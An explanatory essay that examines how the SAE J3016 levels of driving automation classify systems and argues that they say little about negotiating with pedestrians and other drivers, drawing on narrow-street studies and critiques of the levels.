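# The SAE J3016 levels of driving automation and what they leave out about interaction with other road users

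## What interaction on the road involves

Driving automation is hardware and software that takes over part or all of the work of driving. J3016, a standard from the vehicle engineering society SAE International, sorts it into six levels, from none to full automation. The levels describe how a system and a human user divide the driving. But much of driving is dealing with people outside the vehicle, such as a pedestrian who may step off the curb, a cyclist moving out around a pothole, or a driver waiting to merge. Traffic researchers call this interaction, and they use the word more narrowly than people do in everyday speech.

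### Interaction and obstacle avoidance

Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Defining interactions*, define an interaction as a situation in which at least two road users appear to act as they do because both may be about to use the same piece of road at the same time. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on how drivers deal with one another, adopts this definition. Each road user must influence the other, so two drivers on different arms of a junction with traffic lights are usually not interacting, because the lights control who moves.

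Markkula and colleagues apply the two-way condition strictly. Suppose a pedestrian waits at the curb while a car goes by, and the driver neither slows nor looks. Only the pedestrian has adapted to the other, so there was no interaction. It would count as interaction if the driver had seen the pedestrian and then looked away on purpose to show that the car would not stop. A bystander often cannot tell which of these happened, so Markkula and colleagues define interaction by what an observer can reasonably infer, and accept that two observers of the same scene may judge it differently.

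This definition covers when an interaction is under way but not how it proceeds. Wang and colleagues add a definition of social interaction as a sequence of acts in which the participants take account of each other's actions and likely reactions, exchange information, and try to gain the most while giving up the least. The sequence forms a loop. One driver slows, a second driver takes this as an offer and moves forward, and the first driver sees the movement and waits. Both drivers send and receive information throughout.

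A driver has to notice a parked car, judge the gap and steer around it, but the car will stay in the same place whatever the driver does. An oncoming driver, however, may speed up because the first driver slowed down. To predict what the oncoming driver will do, the first driver must also predict what the oncoming driver expects. Some traffic rules already presuppose this kind of prediction. In *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack*, Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022) cite the UK Highway Code's advice not to pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. A vehicle can follow that advice only if its software has some model of how the other driver will respond.

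The reference to gains and losses is the weakest part of the review's definition. It fits research that models traffic with game theory, the mathematics of how rational players choose when the result depends on everyone's choices. But Markkula and colleagues also draw on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who held that people often follow rituals of courtesy without calculating anything. For example, a driver who raises a hand in thanks after getting through a gap gains nothing on the road by doing so. The loop does not depend on this dispute, since people can respond to each other's actions by habit as well as by calculation.

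### Two cars and a narrow street

Parked cars sometimes narrow a street so much that two oncoming vehicles can't pass each other. If the parked cars are all on one side, the driver whose side is blocked should give way to oncoming vehicles under rule 163 of the British Highway Code. If there are parked cars on both sides, no rule determines who goes first. *Communication between drivers in a road bottleneck scenario* treats this second case as typical of city traffic, where drivers often have to negotiate the right of way among themselves.

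Even where the written rule applies, it does not reliably predict what will happen. Youssef, Waterson and Plant (2025), in *That's a bit of a tight squeeze!*, had nine people drive their own cars along a seven-mile route in and around Southampton while thinking aloud, then questioned them using video of the drive. The drivers met oncoming traffic at a narrowing 175 times. Where cars were parked on only one side, the driver on the blocked side went first in 32 percent of cases. Some of those drivers may have reached the narrowing first. With only nine volunteers, the percentages are rough, but the recordings give a good picture of what drivers attend to.

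Each driver begins by predicting the other. From the recordings, Youssef and colleagues distilled five questions that drivers keep asking and answering:

- Who has priority?
- What does the other driver intend?
- Where could either of us pull in?
- Are the vehicles narrow enough to pass side by side after all?
- What can the cars behind us do?

One answer can override another. One participant had priority over an oncoming bus but stopped anyway, because the bus could not have fitted into the gap on its own side. Of the vehicles with no suitable gap to wait in, 91 percent went through first. Cars behind the leading one matter because a driver who has given way to one car will generally keep waiting for those that follow it, a custom that Youssef and colleagues call the "convoy" rule.

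Drivers predict each other's behavior and also give each other information to predict from. Markkula and colleagues divide these signals into two kinds. Implicit communication is behavior that changes the road user's own movement or view and also conveys information to others, such as braking early or pulling toward the curb. Explicit communication, such as a wave, a flash of the headlights or a honk, conveys information without changing the road user's own movement or view. Youssef, Plant and Waterson (2023), in *Narrow Passage Interactions*, asked 243 holders of UK driving licenses how they interpret such signals where the road narrows.

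| What the other driver does | Usual reading | Share of drivers who read it so |
|---|---|---|
| Flashes headlights | Giving way | 93% |
| Pulls in | Giving way | 84% |
| Stops | Giving way | 81% |
| Gestures by hand | Giving way | 74% |
| Slows without stopping | Giving way | 48% |
| Speeds up | Going first | 84% |
| Holds speed | Going first | 82% |
| Stays in the middle of the road | Going first | 81% |

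The headlight flash had the clearest meaning of any signal in the survey, but the Highway Code discourages using it this way. Under rules 110 and 111, in *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, drivers should flash their headlights only to show that they are there, and should never take a flash as an invitation to proceed. On the Southampton drives, headlight flashes occurred in only 4.5 percent of encounters and hand gestures in 3 percent. Drivers communicated mostly through speed and position. A flash or wave before it was settled who would go first always came from the driver who then gave way, while one given on leaving the narrowing was mostly a thank-you from the driver who had gone first.

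A vehicle driven by its automated system has fewer ways to communicate with other road users than a human driver has. Markkula and colleagues point out that its sensors usually do not turn toward what they detect, as a driver's head and eyes do, so other people cannot see what it has noticed. Unless its makers add lights or displays, it has to communicate more through its movement. *Communication via motion* (2021), a study of automated vehicles at road bottlenecks, recommends that they show who is to go first by shifting sideways as well as by changing speed.

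Road users then have to commit to going first or yielding. A custom of first come, first served often decides who goes first, though researchers disagree about how firmly it holds. According to Youssef and colleagues, *Communication between drivers in a road bottleneck scenario* found that the driver who went second had typically been the first to signal. This suggests that the yielding driver does much to settle the order. Wang and colleagues warn that an automated vehicle wavering between yielding and passing would confuse the people around it and could cause a jam or a crash. By contrast, one of the Southampton drivers stayed still, reasoning that "the longer I stay the more indication of you should go."

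In 24 percent of the encounters, both vehicles went through at the same time, typically because the driver on the clear side moved over a little. In others, the first agreement did not last. One oncoming driver had pulled in to let a participant through, but the participant saw that the cars behind the oncoming one had nowhere to go and gave way instead.

Sometimes two drivers read a situation differently, and one of them has to correct for the misunderstanding. Safe Driving for Life's *Driving examiners give advice about flashing headlights* describes an invented near-miss in which a driver flashes his headlights near a row of parked cars. He may be letting a car out of a side road or inviting an oncoming driver, Emily, to come through. The car in the side road pulls out, and Emily has to brake hard. Markkula and colleagues cite research on real crashes that identifies one driver's assumption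 that another will yield as a key factor in fatal crashes at intersections.

Most repairs are simple. A driver who is unsure waits a moment, gestures to clarify, or backs up. The Southampton drivers disliked backing up enough that they took the first suitable gap in 57 percent of encounters, to avoid being caught without one farther on. Repair takes time and requires the other party to hold still. *Communication via motion* included cases in which the automation failed and the vehicle changed its maneuver partway. Human drivers could not control the resulting situation and trusted the vehicle less.

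### Interaction competence

A vehicle can be good at one of these steps and poor at another. Interaction competence, a term that is not part of J3016, means how well a vehicle reads other road users, makes its own intentions readable, and settles with them who goes when. Reading and being readable correspond to the two roles that Wang and colleagues assign to every participant, receiver and sender. The definition also has to include settling, and settling again when the first attempt fails, because a vehicle can do the other two well and still make little progress. An automated car that predicts every oncoming driver correctly, pulls in clearly and always yields would avoid collisions, but on a busy street, given the convoy custom, it might wait behind the parked cars for a very long time. Markkula and colleagues list congestion and frustration among the likely results of such caution.

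A maneuver that works for a human driver could fail for an automated vehicle, because other drivers may be less willing to let it through. In the survey by Youssef and colleagues, drivers ranked vehicle types by how readily they would let each one through. Learners, buses and lorries ranked highest, and sports cars, SUVs, taxis and automated vehicles ranked lowest. On a separate six-point scale, drivers typically said they were "very likely" to give way to an oncoming family car, but only "likely" to give way to an automated vehicle. They may have expected automated vehicles to be cautious and yield anyway. Drivers may also behave differently on the road than they say they would in a questionnaire. Miller, Zgonnikov and colleagues also consider it uncertain whether drivers will extend the first-come custom to automated vehicles.

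Local custom also matters, and some of it is law. In Austria, according to *A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts* (2021), a road user who gives up the right of way must signal this. Unwritten norms govern how closely people follow one another and how they merge. *Operationalizing Dyadic Urban Traffic Interaction Studies* (2025) cites the idea of "social accidents," crashes that happen because people from different social backgrounds misread each other. However, Youssef and colleagues found that British drivers read signals where the road narrows much as German drivers had in earlier studies, although the researchers had expected a difference because the official advice differs. Pulling in and stopping may be understood across countries because they physically clear the way, while the meaning of a headlight flash depends on convention.

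### Names and ranks

Describing interaction competence requires categories, which may or may not have an order. A nominal scale only names kinds. Bus routes 12 and 7, for example, go to different places, but neither is more of a route than the other, even though their names are numbers. An ordinal scale puts things in order, like the finishing places in a race. Second place is behind first and ahead of third, but the ranking doesn't show whether the gap was a second or a minute. The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens set out this distinction in 1946, along with two other kinds of scale on which distances between values are meaningful.

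The research on narrow streets uses both categories and ranks. "Went first," "went second" and "went through together" are categories of outcome, and none is inherently better driving than the others. The six survey answers, from "definitely not" to "definitely," are ranks. Youssef and colleagues compared these answers mainly with statistical tests that use only their order, because nobody knows whether the step from "unlikely" to "likely" is as large as the step from "very likely" to "definitely."

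A number alone does not show what kind of scale it belongs to. Claiming that one vehicle interacts better than another requires at least an ordinal scale, and the order may change with the setting. One vehicle might do better with hesitant learners in Southampton and another with bus drivers in Vienna, so a ranking means little unless it specifies the road users and places it applies to.

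## How SAE J3016 assigns a level

SAE International defines the six levels of J3016, numbered 0 to 5, as categories based on the roles that a design gives to the user and the system. The levels do not measure how well either performs, though people easily take the numbers for a ranking.

### Origins and editions

In July 2013, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) published a report on the legal consequences of vehicle automation that included a scheme of five levels. According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an SAE task force reviewed the report, discussed it with BASt and adopted most of the scheme. It added a sixth level for full automation, changed the names to fit, and defined supporting terms. The first edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle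 Automated Driving* (2014), came out in January 2014. It gave complete definitions only for the upper levels and described the lower ones as points of reference.

SAE revised J3016 in September 2016 and June 2018. It prepared the April 2021 edition with ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, which published a technically equivalent document that August as PAS 22736. The standard's scope had widened by then. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) traces how J3016 grew from a technical vocabulary to cover the roles of people, and later fleet operations and remote assistance centers.

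The standards catalogue Nimonik lists a newer edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, dated September 20, 2026, as the current revision. Its scope statement keeps Levels 0 to 5 but replaces their short names with plainer descriptions. It describes Level 2, formerly "partial driving automation," as driver support for steering and speed under continual supervision. SAE cautions that these descriptions are not the definitions and that the document is not a safety standard.

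ISO has not yet updated its counterpart and still lists the 2021 document, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, as its published text. The iTeh catalogue marks that document as due for revision, and an entry of the same title from DIN, the German standards body, dates the start of the revision project to August 2023. The April 2021 definitions also remain in use in research. For example, *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) builds on them.

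### The driving task and its parts

The levels rest on the idea of a dynamic driving task, or DDT, which is the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. In the April 2021 edition it has six subtasks:

1. Steering.
2. Speeding up and slowing down.
3. Monitoring the surroundings, which means detecting, recognizing and classifying objects and events and preparing a response.
4. Carrying out the response.
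5. Planning maneuvers.
6. Making the vehicle easier to notice, with lights, horn, signals or gestures.

Subtasks 3 and 4 together make up object and event detection and response, or OEDR. SAE follows a 1985 paper by J. A. Michon in dividing driving into strategic, tactical and operational effort, but counts only the tactical and operational parts as DDT. This excludes strategic choices, such as whether to make a trip and where to go. On a street narrowed by parked cars, the choice to use that street is strategic, deciding whether to pull in for an oncoming car is tactical, and making small steering corrections while passing it is operational.

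The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which a feature is designed to work. It can include the type of road, the weather, the time of day, the speed and the traffic. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

Fallback is what a person or system does when a failure keeps the driving automation system from doing its part reliably, or when the vehicle leaves its ODD. A person can keep driving if the vehicle still works. A system performs the fallback by reaching a "minimal risk condition," a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. This stop can be on the shoulder or in the vehicle's own lane. SAE treats driving and fallback as separate abilities because a system may be able to perform the whole DDT in normal operation but not be able to stop safely in every situation that requires it.

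### Five questions

To classify a feature, its manufacturer answers five questions about what the system does:

- Does it perform either the steering or the speed control?
- Does it perform both at the same time?
- Does it also perform the OEDR?
- Does it also perform the fallback?
- Does it have a limited ODD?

If the answer to the first question is no, the feature is at Level 0. Each yes to the first four questions raises it one level. The fifth question separates Level 4, where the ODD has limits, from Level 5, where it has none.

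| Level | Name (2021) | Steering and speed | OEDR | Fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited |
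| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The main division is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, a human drives with support from the system. From Level 3 upward, the system performs the entire DDT while it is on, and SAE calls it an automated driving system (ADS). The wider term, driving automation system, covers Levels 1 to 5. In SAE International's interview *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, illustrated the division with General Motors' Super Cruise, a Level 2 system. Super Cruise steers and controls speed, and drivers can take their hands off the wheel. But it does not perform the complete OEDR, so the person in the driver's seat has to keep watching the road and is still driving.

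SAE J3016 assigns a level to each driving automation feature, and one car may have several features. SAE gives the example of a car with Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway feature, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. The car's level at any moment is the level of the feature in use.

### Three assignments

Adaptive cruise control is a Level 1 feature because it controls speed to keep a steady gap to the vehicle ahead while the driver steers. It detects that vehicle but cannot recognize or respond to some events, so the driver must complete the object and event detection and response (OEDR), for example by braking when the feature fails to hold the gap in a curve. If the feature stops working, the driver performs the fallback by taking over speed control as well.

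SAE J3016 counts a feature as driving automation only if it is sustained, meaning that it responds to outside events and keeps working between them. Conventional cruise control is Level 0 because it holds its speed whatever is on the road ahead. Automatic emergency braking responds to events, but only for a moment, so it does not change the driver's role and is not driving automation either.

A traffic-jam feature might drive by itself in dense freeway traffic while its user is free to do something else. It steers, controls speed and performs the complete OEDR. When the traffic clears, the feature reaches the limit of its ODD and issues a "request to intervene," and the user is supposed to take over. Because the design relies on the user for fallback at least some of the time, the answer to the fourth question is no, and the feature is Level 3.

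SAE calls this person a fallback-ready user. The user need not watch the road but has to remain receptive to a request to take over, and to obvious faults such as a burst tire. SAE compares this to noticing a ringing telephone without having monitored it. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. Wendling added that a handover in an urgent, safety-critical situation makes no sense, so the vehicle has to deal with the emergency first.

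If the manufacturer improves the feature so that it pulls onto the shoulder whenever one is free, it remains Level 3, because it would still need its user on a bridge without a shoulder. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition whenever one is necessary. A Level 4 freeway feature may also alert the person in the driver's seat as the freeway ends, and that person may take over to finish the trip. But they have no duty to respond, and if they sleep through the alert, the system performs the fallback.

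The third case is a robotaxi, which carries paying passengers with no human driver on board. It is Level 4 if it performs the entire DDT within one part of a city and can bring itself to a safe stop after a failure or at the edge of that area. A person elsewhere may still help when the robotaxi gets stuck, and whether it stays at Level 4 depends on the kind of help the design relies on.

### Help from a distance

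SAE International defines remote assistance as information or advice that a distant human gives a driverless vehicle so that it can continue its trip when its ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. In one of SAE's examples, a vehicle has stopped because an object in its lane seems too large to drive over. The remote assistant sees through the vehicle's cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. In another example, the assistant provides a new path around unannounced roadworks. In both cases, the ADS performs the complete DDT, including the OEDR along the new path.

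A remote driver performs some or all of the dynamic driving task or the fallback in real time, for instance by steering and braking over a wireless link, and has the authority to overrule the automated driving system. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), public presentations by companies such as Zoox and Waymo mostly show remote assistance instead, in which an operator sets waypoints with a mouse and keyboard and the vehicle's own system handles the lower-order driving. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) cites similar testimony to lawmakers that remote operators only advise the system when requested and do not "control, steer, or drive."

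The robotaxi remains at Level 4 with remote assistance because its fallback does not depend on the assistant. If nobody answers its request for advice, the vehicle may sit behind an obstacle for a long time and inconvenience the people around it, but its ADS can still bring it to a minimal risk condition. If the design instead relies on a remote person to perform the fallback, even if only occasionally, the robotaxi is Level 3, for the same reason as the traffic-jam feature. That person is a remote fallback-ready user, who must be receptive to requests and able to operate the vehicle in close to real time. Editions before 2021 restricted vehicles designed for driverless operation to Levels 4 and 5. The April 2021 edition also allows them at Level 3, so a vehicle with an empty driver's seat is not necessarily Level 4.

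Wendling explained the distinction between Level 3 and Level 4 with the example of a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked car. The vehicle can get past only by crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane, so it signals the fleet's operations center. If a person there steers it around with a joystick, Wendling said, the vehicle is Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the maneuver itself, it is Level 4.

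The standard is less strict about joystick control than this example suggests. It describes a Level 4 delivery vehicle that parks itself at the roadside after a failure, after which a remote driver brings it back to its yard. The vehicle is still Level 4 because it completed the fallback without help. A Level 4 design may also let a remote driver perform the fallback, as long as the system could have done so itself. On this reading, a robotaxi that can stop safely behind the double-parked car without help would still be Level 4 if someone then steered it past. It would be Level 3 if it needed that person to reach a safe state.

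Other classifications define remote roles differently. Shi and colleagues note that J3016 allows a remote driver to be inside the vehicle, if that person is not in the driver's seat using the built-in controls, while several other bodies require the remote driver to be outside. They also describe a 2025 proposal by Wolf and colleagues for a separate category, "remote intervention," which covers actions such as triggering a safe stop or sounding the horn remotely. J3016 has no such category. It lists sounding the horn among the subtasks of the DDT, so under a literal reading, a person who does this remotely is a remote driver for that moment. A remote operator's job may therefore be harder to classify than the two definitions suggest.

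### What a level does not establish

Three notes in section 8 of the April 2021 edition limit what anyone can conclude from a level. Under section 8.2, manufacturers assign levels according to design intent, and no complete set of tests could identify or verify a feature's level. More testing would not solve this, because a level describes the roles a design gives to the system and the user, and different designs can produce the same behavior on the road.

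Someone watching from the sidewalk could not tell a Level 4 vehicle from a Level 3 vehicle if both stopped the same way in the middle of a lane. The Level 4 vehicle may have performed the fallback itself and stopped there as its minimal risk condition. The Level 3 vehicle may have stopped because its user ignored a request to intervene. SAE calls this second kind of stop a "failure mitigation strategy" and does not count it as fallback.

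Poor performance does not automatically change a level. A feature designed for Level 5 does not drop to Level 4 just because it cannot handle one road. A Level 3 user who falls asleep is still the fallback-ready user, though no longer fit for the role. A Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 during road tests with a supervising driver on board, because the level reflects the intended product.

This keeps a temporary fault from changing a feature's classification, but it also makes outsiders depend heavily on the manufacturer's word. Wendling answered that a company that sold a Level 2 feature as Level 3 would face serious liability, and that its competitors would probably expose it. Both checks operate outside the standard, which is voluntary and has no procedure for challenging an assigned level.

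Section 8.3 defines the levels as nominal, so they do not rank systems by merit, technical sophistication or order of deployment. The levels still have some order, because the system takes over more of the work at each step from Level 0 to Level 4, and SAE describes a "step-wise progression" through them. A Level 4 system therefore has a larger role than a Level 2 system, but it does not necessarily drive better.

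The same section rules out fractional levels. A Level 3 feature that can reach a safe stop by itself in most situations is not a Level 3.5 or a partial Level 4, because its user still has to be ready for the remaining situations. Wendling dismissed the marketing term "Level 2-Plus" for a similar reason. A feature that handles everything except its own mistakes is not an ADS, because its user has to keep paying attention.

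According to Section 8.1, J3016 imposes no requirements and implies no judgment of how well a system performs. For example, SAE says a feature that sometimes relies on a remote person for the fallback is not Level 4, but that it would be wrong to call the feature "non-compliant" or "unsafe" for that reason. Meeting the definition of Level 4 does not make a feature safe either. Two robotaxis could both be Level 4 even if one gets through narrow streets smoothly and the other keeps stopping for oncoming cars that have already given way.

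### A level and its conditions

A level also conveys little without the conditions that go with it. The driverless shuttles that have carried people around airports for decades count as Level 4, but they follow a fixed course behind barriers that keep everyone else out. A Level 3 feature that drives on open roads in traffic and bad weather poses a much harder technical problem. SAE uses this comparison to explain why an accurate description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 has to include both its level and its ODD, a combination it calls a "usage specification."

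SAE regards the division of roles and the operating conditions (the ODD) as independent of each other, but for simplicity J3016 combines them into a single scale. The ODD affects the level number only at Level 5, which requires a system that can drive wherever a typically skilled human reasonably could. A Level 5 vehicle may still pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm that would also stop a human driver. It may also stay within the United States for legal or business reasons, as long as its technology could handle the roads across the border.

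Below Level 5, a company may limit a feature's operational design domain (ODD) for reasons other than technical weakness. It may restrict its vehicles to certain districts because it expects little revenue elsewhere or wants to manage its risk. Each feature has only one ODD, which can combine many variables, and the feature works as designed only when all of them are within bounds. Features at Levels 3 and 4 must monitor these limits themselves and prevent operation outside them. A brief change in conditions does not necessarily count as leaving the ODD. If the lane markings fade for a short stretch, for example, a Level 3 highway feature may use its map or follow the car ahead until they reappear.

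J3016 gives much less detail about how to describe an ODD than about the roles, because the range of possible conditions is so wide. Work on this continues. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), SAE's on-road automated driving committee has created an exploratory group to develop the idea of a usage specification, and the group first met in February 2024.

### The chair's defense

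In the 2021 interview, Wendling acknowledged that J3016 had been controversial from the start. Wendling defended it as a convention that "could be other than it is" but is at least comprehensive and internally coherent, and added that critics could not even make their arguments without its framework and vocabulary. Section 8.1 also describes the taxonomy as a convention based on reasoned agreement.

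This is a good answer to anyone who calls the levels false, because a convention for dividing a range of designs can't be false in the way a measurement can. But a coherent convention can still be unhelpful for a given purpose, and the division of labor between user and system may not be what a regulator, a buyer or a pedestrian most needs to know. Wendling did not claim that J3016 should cover every such need, and compared it to a constitution, under which other SAE groups write more specific documents, including one on maneuvers and behaviors.

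Wendling also called J3016 an engineering standard that is "not really aimed at the general public," but the document's own guiding principles include usefulness in law, media and public discourse. Kim (2026) objects that the media and the public also discuss driving automation, yet the standard's language suits only technical experts. SAE had already published a simplified chart for lay readers, but Wendling conceded that its designers had found no correct way to draw the OEDR. In September 2026, SAE introduced plainer level descriptions to make the differences easier to understand, which addresses part of Kim's objection.

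## What J3016 says about other road users, and its critics

J3016 gives pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers no role, and its scope statement mentions them only to explain what a public road is. SAE International divides the driving among three "primary actors": the human user, the driving automation system, and the vehicle's other systems and components. These other systems and components don't affect the automation level because they don't change what the user has to do. A user can be a driver, a passenger, a fallback-ready user, a remote assistant, or a dispatcher who sends driverless vehicles out, but not someone waiting to cross the road in front of the vehicle.

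### Where other people appear in the text

J3016 mostly presents other road users as things to respond to. Driving automation has to keep working through "external events," and SAE's examples are other vehicles, lane markings and traffic signs. SAE thus groups oncoming drivers, who may speed up, hesitate or wave, with lane markings, which don't move. SAE later lists emergency braking in response to other road users' actions among the abilities of an automated driving system (ADS), but this is collision avoidance, and the same passage applies it to objects.

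J3016 mentions communication from outside the vehicle in a note on who does not count as a remote driver. SAE International gives three examples: a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign, a driver who flashes headlamps to encourage overtaking, and a pedestrian who announces their presence by short-range radio. Each "merely creates driving-relevant conditions" that the ADS senses or receives. This is sensible as a definition of remote driving, since none of these people is steering. But the officer is giving an order that overrides a sign, the driver is making an offer that the vehicle need not act on, and the pedestrian is only supplying information. The phrase "driving-relevant conditions" covers all three, and would also cover rain. The note does not require finer distinctions, but the rest of the standard does not make them either.

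Police and emergency workers appear in two other places, and both times a human deals with them. In SAE's Level 3 examples, emergency personnel are rerouting traffic around a crash, so the system issues a request to intervene and a person takes over, either in the car or remotely. For driverless fleets, SAE lists dealing with police and emergency responders among the functions of fleet operations. The loudspeaker example is the only one in which the ADS itself receives an officer's instruction, and SAE doesn't describe what the vehicle should do in response.

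J3016 includes a vehicle's signals in the dynamic driving task (DDT), but only under the subtask of making the vehicle easier to notice, which SAE calls "enhancing conspicuity." A turn signal also indicates an intention, and a wave or a headlight flash can yield the right of way. Drivers communicate far more often through speed and position, which J3016 covers under other subtasks without mentioning that people outside the vehicle interpret them.

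On a more generous reading, the DDT includes settling who goes first, because this is a tactical function and SAE's list of subtasks is explicitly incomplete. Object and event detection and response (OEDR) also requires an "appropriate" response, and moving forward when another driver gives way is surely appropriate. This reading is probably right, since otherwise nobody in a driverless vehicle would have the job. But it means that nearly everything the standard requires of a vehicle in its dealings with other people depends on the word "appropriate", which the standard doesn't define.

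The definition of Level 5 comes closest to a standard of skill, because it compares the system with a "typically skilled human driver." The comparison defines the places and conditions in which the system should be able to drive. One could argue that it also covers negotiating with other road users, because typical drivers get through narrow streets every day. But while SAE excuses the system from flooded roads and glare ice, it does not mention a junction where nobody lets anyone in. The comparison also describes a design aim, not a test the vehicle must pass.

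### Two robotaxis on a narrow street

Suppose two companies each design a Level 4 robotaxi for the same part of a city. Both vehicles come to a street where parked cars on both sides leave room for only one vehicle.

The first robotaxi detects that an oncoming driver has slowed and pulled in. It treats this as an offer to go first, moves toward the middle of the road to show that it is accepting, and drives through. On another trip, the oncoming driver does not give way, so the robotaxi pulls in, waits for that car and the one behind it, and then edges out to show that it is ready to go next.

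The second robotaxi stops before the narrow part whenever anything is approaching from the other end. If an oncoming driver pulls over to let it through, it keeps waiting because a vehicle is still there. After a few seconds the driver gives up and comes through, and the cars behind follow. This robotaxi can drive down the street without trouble in the middle of the night, but it could wait indefinitely at rush hour.

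Both robotaxis are Level 4, because the five questions that determine a level have the same answers for both. Each vehicle steers and controls its speed at the same time. Each also performs the OEDR, since the second robotaxi, like the first, detects every oncoming car, recognizes it as a car, and responds by staying put. Each can bring itself to a safe stop after a failure, and each has a limited operational design domain (ODD).

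The level depends on whether the system or a human has the job of performing the complete OEDR. No human has that job in the second robotaxi, so it belongs to the system, even if waiting forever is not an appropriate response. If the robotaxi were classified as Level 2 because of that failure, the classification would imply a supervising driver, which the robotaxi doesn't have.

Fallback doesn't distinguish the two vehicles either, because nothing has happened that would require it. The second robotaxi's sensors and computers work, it is inside its district, and it is behaving as designed. It is Level 4 whether or not it asks a remote assistant for advice.

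The ODD is the only place in J3016 where the difference between the two companies' robotaxis could show up. The second company's ODD could exclude streets where two vehicles can't pass each other. Its robotaxi would still be Level 4, but its usage specification would now differ from its competitor's. The ODD is a poor fit for this difference, though, because the vehicle can drive down such a street well when it's empty. It can't deal with oncoming drivers who expect it to take its turn, so an accurate ODD would have to describe those drivers and what they do.

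Comparing vehicles at different levels is no better guide. A Level 2 car with an attentive driver would get through at rush hour sooner than the second robotaxi, and so would an old car with no automation, because a person would negotiate with other road users.

The example is invented and shows only that a Level 4 vehicle could behave either way. Determining how real vehicles behave requires evidence, some of which comes from driverless cars that mishandled stopped school buses and dark traffic lights.

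Some researchers distinguish a system's level from its competence. *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), a study of external displays that signal to pedestrians, takes a Level 5 system as given and treats its interactions with pedestrians as a separate problem. The system's safety benefits depend on those interactions, which remain poorly understood. Other sources conflate level and competence. *Applying MambaAttention, TabPFN, and TabTransformers to Classify SAE Automation Levels in Crashes* (2025) introduces J3016 as a way to classify "vehicle automation capabilities," just after linking higher levels of automation to fewer conflicts and crashes. In the trade press, Huang's *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model* (2026) describes a shift toward "Level 2+ systems that mimic Level 3 performance." Taken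 literally, this makes little sense, because Level 3 is distinguished by the user being allowed to stop watching the road, which a system can't mimic by driving well.

### Conditions in place of levels

*A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use J3016, draws repeatedly on a 2020 critique by Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe. The two social researchers had spent three years working with and interviewing developers of self-driving vehicles. Of the well-known critics of the levels, they come closest to criticizing what J3016 leaves out about other road users.

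Stayton and Stilgoe argued that a scale from 0 to 5 looks like a path to full automation. It encourages people to believe that automation grows steadily, that each step replaces some human work, and that more automation is better. SAE had added a statement that the levels are only nominal, but Stayton and Stilgoe thought this went against how people understand numbers. They also considered full automation unreachable. A car that can handle the streets of Phoenix would fail in Rome or New Delhi, and since every real system works only under some conditions, they saw no sense in a category for systems that work under all of them.

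They contrast the conditions on streets with those on railways. Automated trains have carried passengers on London's Victoria Line since 1968 and on the Docklands Light Railway since 1987. Railways also have a numbered scale of automation, which works well enough because the track is closed and everyone around it knows what the train will do. Streets are open to anybody, and whether a vehicle succeeds on them depends on the road layout, the digital infrastructure, the local rules and the habits of the people nearby. J3016 puts all of this into the ODD and lets the manufacturer specify it. As a result, the label "Level 4" applied both to Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and to small shuttles on their own track at Heathrow Airport.

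Stayton and Stilgoe add that the levels include little about how other road users behave, although some developers had begun to admit that their vehicles might need cyclists and pedestrians to behave more predictably. If a vehicle works only when the people around it change their habits, those people bear part of the burden of automation, and the levels don't show this. Stayton and Stilgoe therefore want descriptions to state what else a system needs to work as designed, and to focus less on the driving task and more on place, infrastructure and road rules. They also want developers to stop using numbers that imply an order of difficulty or value.

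Stayton and Stilgoe's criticism of the ODD is a little too harsh as a reading of the April 2021 text. SAE International itself uses the airport shuttle to show why a level means little without its ODD. Its definition of an ODD also allows for "certain traffic or roadway characteristics," so a manufacturer could list social conditions there without breaking any rule. But SAE's own examples include road types, weather, lighting, lane markings, barriers, median strips, and traffic that is dense, slow or mixed. None of them concerns how people treat one another, so Stayton and Stilgoe are right about what the standard leads a manufacturer to focus on.

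Their argument that a prototype with a safety driver is at most Level 3 by SAE's own definition is weaker. The 2021 edition classifies a prototype by its intended design, so one designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even with a safety driver. They had good reason to object to that rule, since a test vehicle carries the risks of human supervision whatever its makers hope to sell later. But this is an objection to SAE's definition, which does not limit such a prototype to Level 3.

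In a statement of conditions, the second of the two robotaxi companies would have to disclose that its vehicle gets through narrow streets only when oncoming traffic leaves long gaps. A city could then weigh the demand this weakness places on other people before letting the vehicle in.

This remedy has two problems. J3016 requires Level 3 and Level 4 features to detect when they are about to leave their ODD, and a vehicle can detect rain much more easily than it can detect that local drivers have become less patient. A list of conditions also does not specify how the vehicle behaves when the conditions hold. Two vehicles might both need gaps of ten seconds, and one of them might still confuse other road users by creeping forward and stopping again.

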